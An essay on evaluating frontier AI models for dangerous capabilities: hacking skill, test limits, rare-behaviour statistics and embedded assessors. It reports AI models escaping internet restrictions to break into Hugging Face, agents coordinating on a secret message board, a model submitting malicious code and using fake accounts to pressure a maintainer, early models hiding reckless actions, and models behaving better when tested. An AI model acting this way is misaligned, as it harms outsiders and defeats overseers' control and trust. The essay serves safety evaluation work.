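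Epoch AI estimated, mostly from tests of exploits, that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. At the lower end, it would be no further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI is less sure that the model was also a large advance in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations using the model had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, a program its developers had already checked with other AI tools, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

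The model seems to have made a real jump in writing complete exploits, but it is less certain that it made one in the skills that lead up to them. A forecaster could have predicted the direction of the improvement but would have struggled to predict when whole attacks would start to succeed.

### Whether anyone trained it to hack

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, the skills are emergent in the sense that nobody trained for them.

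There is some reason to doubt this. Hacking is almost perfectly suited to the trial-and-error training that developers now use. Free software provides many targets, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic had also been testing its models' hacking skills for some time, so it could have turned its tests into training exercises without much extra work. Training aimed at hacking would also explain an unusually large improvement in that skill.

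This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic's staff, unlike outsiders, know how they trained the model. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out training on related skills, and a model that practises fixing security flaws will also learn a good deal about exploiting them. Comparing successive models can't establish emergence under the 2022 definition here, just as it couldn't for the ARC-AGI-3 scores.

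Whether Mythos Preview's skills came from general improvement or targeted training matters more for predicting what other companies' models will do than for deciding whether to test this one. If the skills came from general improvement, every developer will eventually get them, including those that aren't looking for them. If they came from targeted training, other developers could copy the method with smaller models, perhaps quite cheaply. Either way, Anthropic had to test Mythos Preview to find out how good it was. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

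### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced another discovery from testing unreleased models. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

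The companies say they test models on cryptography to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time to act, and in this case they achieved both. If either company had released its model without testing it, an attacker might have found the same weaknesses and kept them secret.

Keeping the models private is only a partial solution. Withholding a model that is good at hacking prevents outsiders from using its skill, but these weaknesses have always existed, and anyone with another capable model or enough mathematical talent could find them too. Two companies found them separately in the same few months. The test was useful mainly because it warned people to replace the vulnerable systems, which they would have to do even if neither company ever released its model.

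Researchers found these weaknesses because they had decided to test cryptographic skill. The case is therefore much weaker evidence that a developer would notice a dangerous ability in a field nobody had thought to examine.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

A test can show that a model is able to complete an attack under the tested conditions, but a failure may be due to the prompt, the budget, the scoring or the version of the model rather than a lack of ability. GPT-3's users learned this from their early experiments with prompts.

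The AI Security Institute's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", represents a site where computers control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the institute warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment. Epoch AI later noted that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's system card reports that an early snapshot of the model failed a test of this kind, so the institute's first result probably came from an early version too. That result understated the abilities of the version that partners were already using.

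Outside testers tend to get limited access, little information and not much time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In one outside test of Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research, the experiments took so long that the model could run only a few, and Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound. The institute's hacking results are also a lower bound, because performance was still improving when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

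Mistakes in scoring can also hide an ability. Anthropic discovered that one of its hacking tests had been marking some correct answers as wrong, and corrected its figures for older models. It also reports finding oversights late in its evaluation that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it is not confident that it has found them all.

In the Firefox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better after the researchers removed the two most exploitable flaws. From reading a few of its attempts, they suspect that it had correctly picked those two as the most promising but lacked the skill to use them. Without them, it explored the others. A tester who had run only the original version would have underrated the model.

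Tests can be too easy as well. Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems in one hacking benchmark on every attempt, so the benchmark could not measure how much harder a problem it could solve. Cheng and colleagues write that no public benchmark of exploits was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. Carlini and colleagues therefore had it look for undiscovered flaws, which also meant it could not be remembering answers from its training data.

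Outsiders find it harder to test whether models can exploit unpublished flaws. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that doing so responsibly would mean buying information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

### How rare behaviour escapes a test

Some dangers are things that a model does only occasionally, such as deleting a user's files to finish a task. Testers then need to know how many trials are enough. If the behaviour occurs in a share p of uses, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

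(1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. If a tester runs 1,000 trials without seeing the behaviour, its rate is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.3 per cent. But people may use a popular model ten million times in a day, and a rate of 0.3 per cent would then mean 30,000 occurrences a day. The table shows what happens at different rates.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected occurrences in ten million uses |
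|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 100 |

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses will almost certainly be missed by 1,000 tests, then appear about 100 times in ten million uses. This could happen even if the developer made no mistakes and the tests perfectly represented what users do.

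Testers can improve these odds by choosing situations in which the behaviour is more likely than in ordinary use. If it is a hundred times as likely, the rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and 1,000 tests have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. Testers can also use software to run hundreds of thousands of tests. But a thousand variations on one prompt are much less informative than a thousand different situations, because the model will probably respond to most of the variations in the same way. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would.

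A test made up of hacking problems won't reveal that a model can design a pathogen, no matter how many problems it includes. Anthropic partly addressed this limitation by giving outside partners an early version to explore as they liked, and its own staff used the model for everyday work for six weeks before the announcement. Both are sensible ways to find something unexpected, but neither can show that nothing unexpected remains.

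### Harm before release

A model can do harm before the public gets access to it, even while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally on hacking problems got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents had collaborated through a secret message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages.

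Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is convincing, since a test shortly before release can protect the public but does nothing about what the model has already done inside the company. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that release to outsiders is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". That claim is too strong for misuse, since most criminals still can't use a model until its developer releases it or someone steals it.

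Outside testing has led to incidents too. In another July 2026 test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. It reported that no harm resulted, but the maintainer had not agreed to take part. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents at two of its outside testing partners in which a model went beyond the intended limits of the test.

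These incidents show that some choices that make a test more informative also make an accident more dangerous. Testers turn off safeguards to measure a model's full ability, and may give it internet access to make the test realistic. A model in a sealed environment can't attack a stranger's project, but the tester may learn less about what it would do outside. If a model might be able to break out of its environment, the developer needs some evidence about its hacking skill before running the most realistic test of that skill.

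### Earlier checks

Developers can respond by testing sooner. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

The one-day review before internal use was a good idea, but it did not catch everything. During testing and early internal use, early versions of the model occasionally took reckless measures to complete difficult tasks, and in a few cases seemed to hide what they had done. A one-day review is likely to miss behaviour this rare, but it can still catch common problems. Staff can then start using the model with limited permissions while monitoring provides more evidence.

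The AI Security Institute suggests testing at points where the risk may have changed. One is when a model in training surpasses the best previous model on general benchmarks, which take few resources to run. Others come after release, such as when a developer connects the model to new tools or lets customers fine-tune it, or when outside researchers find better ways to draw out its abilities. This uses fewer resources than running every test every week, but a trigger based on general benchmarks could miss a jump in one dangerous skill.

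### Assessors inside the company

A more ambitious proposal is to give independent assessors access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, much as inspectors work inside nuclear power stations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these assessors examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to raise serious concerns with the company's board or another oversight body.

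In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. They could not question the model or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

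In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent assessors access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them.

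Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of the promise because each gives access only to selected material. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or it can be established independently. Apollo Research may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers at least know that a gap exists.

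Assessors may also lack independence from the company whose model they test. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that assessors should have no other significant business with the company, should keep control over what they publish, and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the OpenAI programme looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

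Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the forum's members are independent enough. Many of them have received money from the same group of charities, and some of their leaders have worked for one another or for AI companies. These ties don't make their findings wrong, and people with the right skills are likely to know each other in a small field. But the ties are a good reason to include assessors from outside that circle and to have all assessors publish their methods, so that critics can check the work without trusting the people who did it.

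Even an independent assessor with full access might not produce anything useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this doubt in its title, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that the exercise "may not amount to much" if assessors lack resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo Research proposes that developers make specific claims about safety, which assessors then try to disprove. One claim in the OpenAI programme is that models have not tried to undermine the company's control during internal use. An assessor could disprove this with one clear example, but finding none would be reassuring only in proportion to how much activity the assessor had examined.

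Access to records of internal use could help a great deal in finding rare behaviours. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks and a behaviour occurs once in 100,000, the records should contain about ten examples, whereas 1,000 tests would probably contain none. Someone still has to recognise those examples among the million tasks. The records also mostly cover the work an AI company does, such as writing code and running experiments, so they provide little evidence about what millions of other people will ask the model to do.
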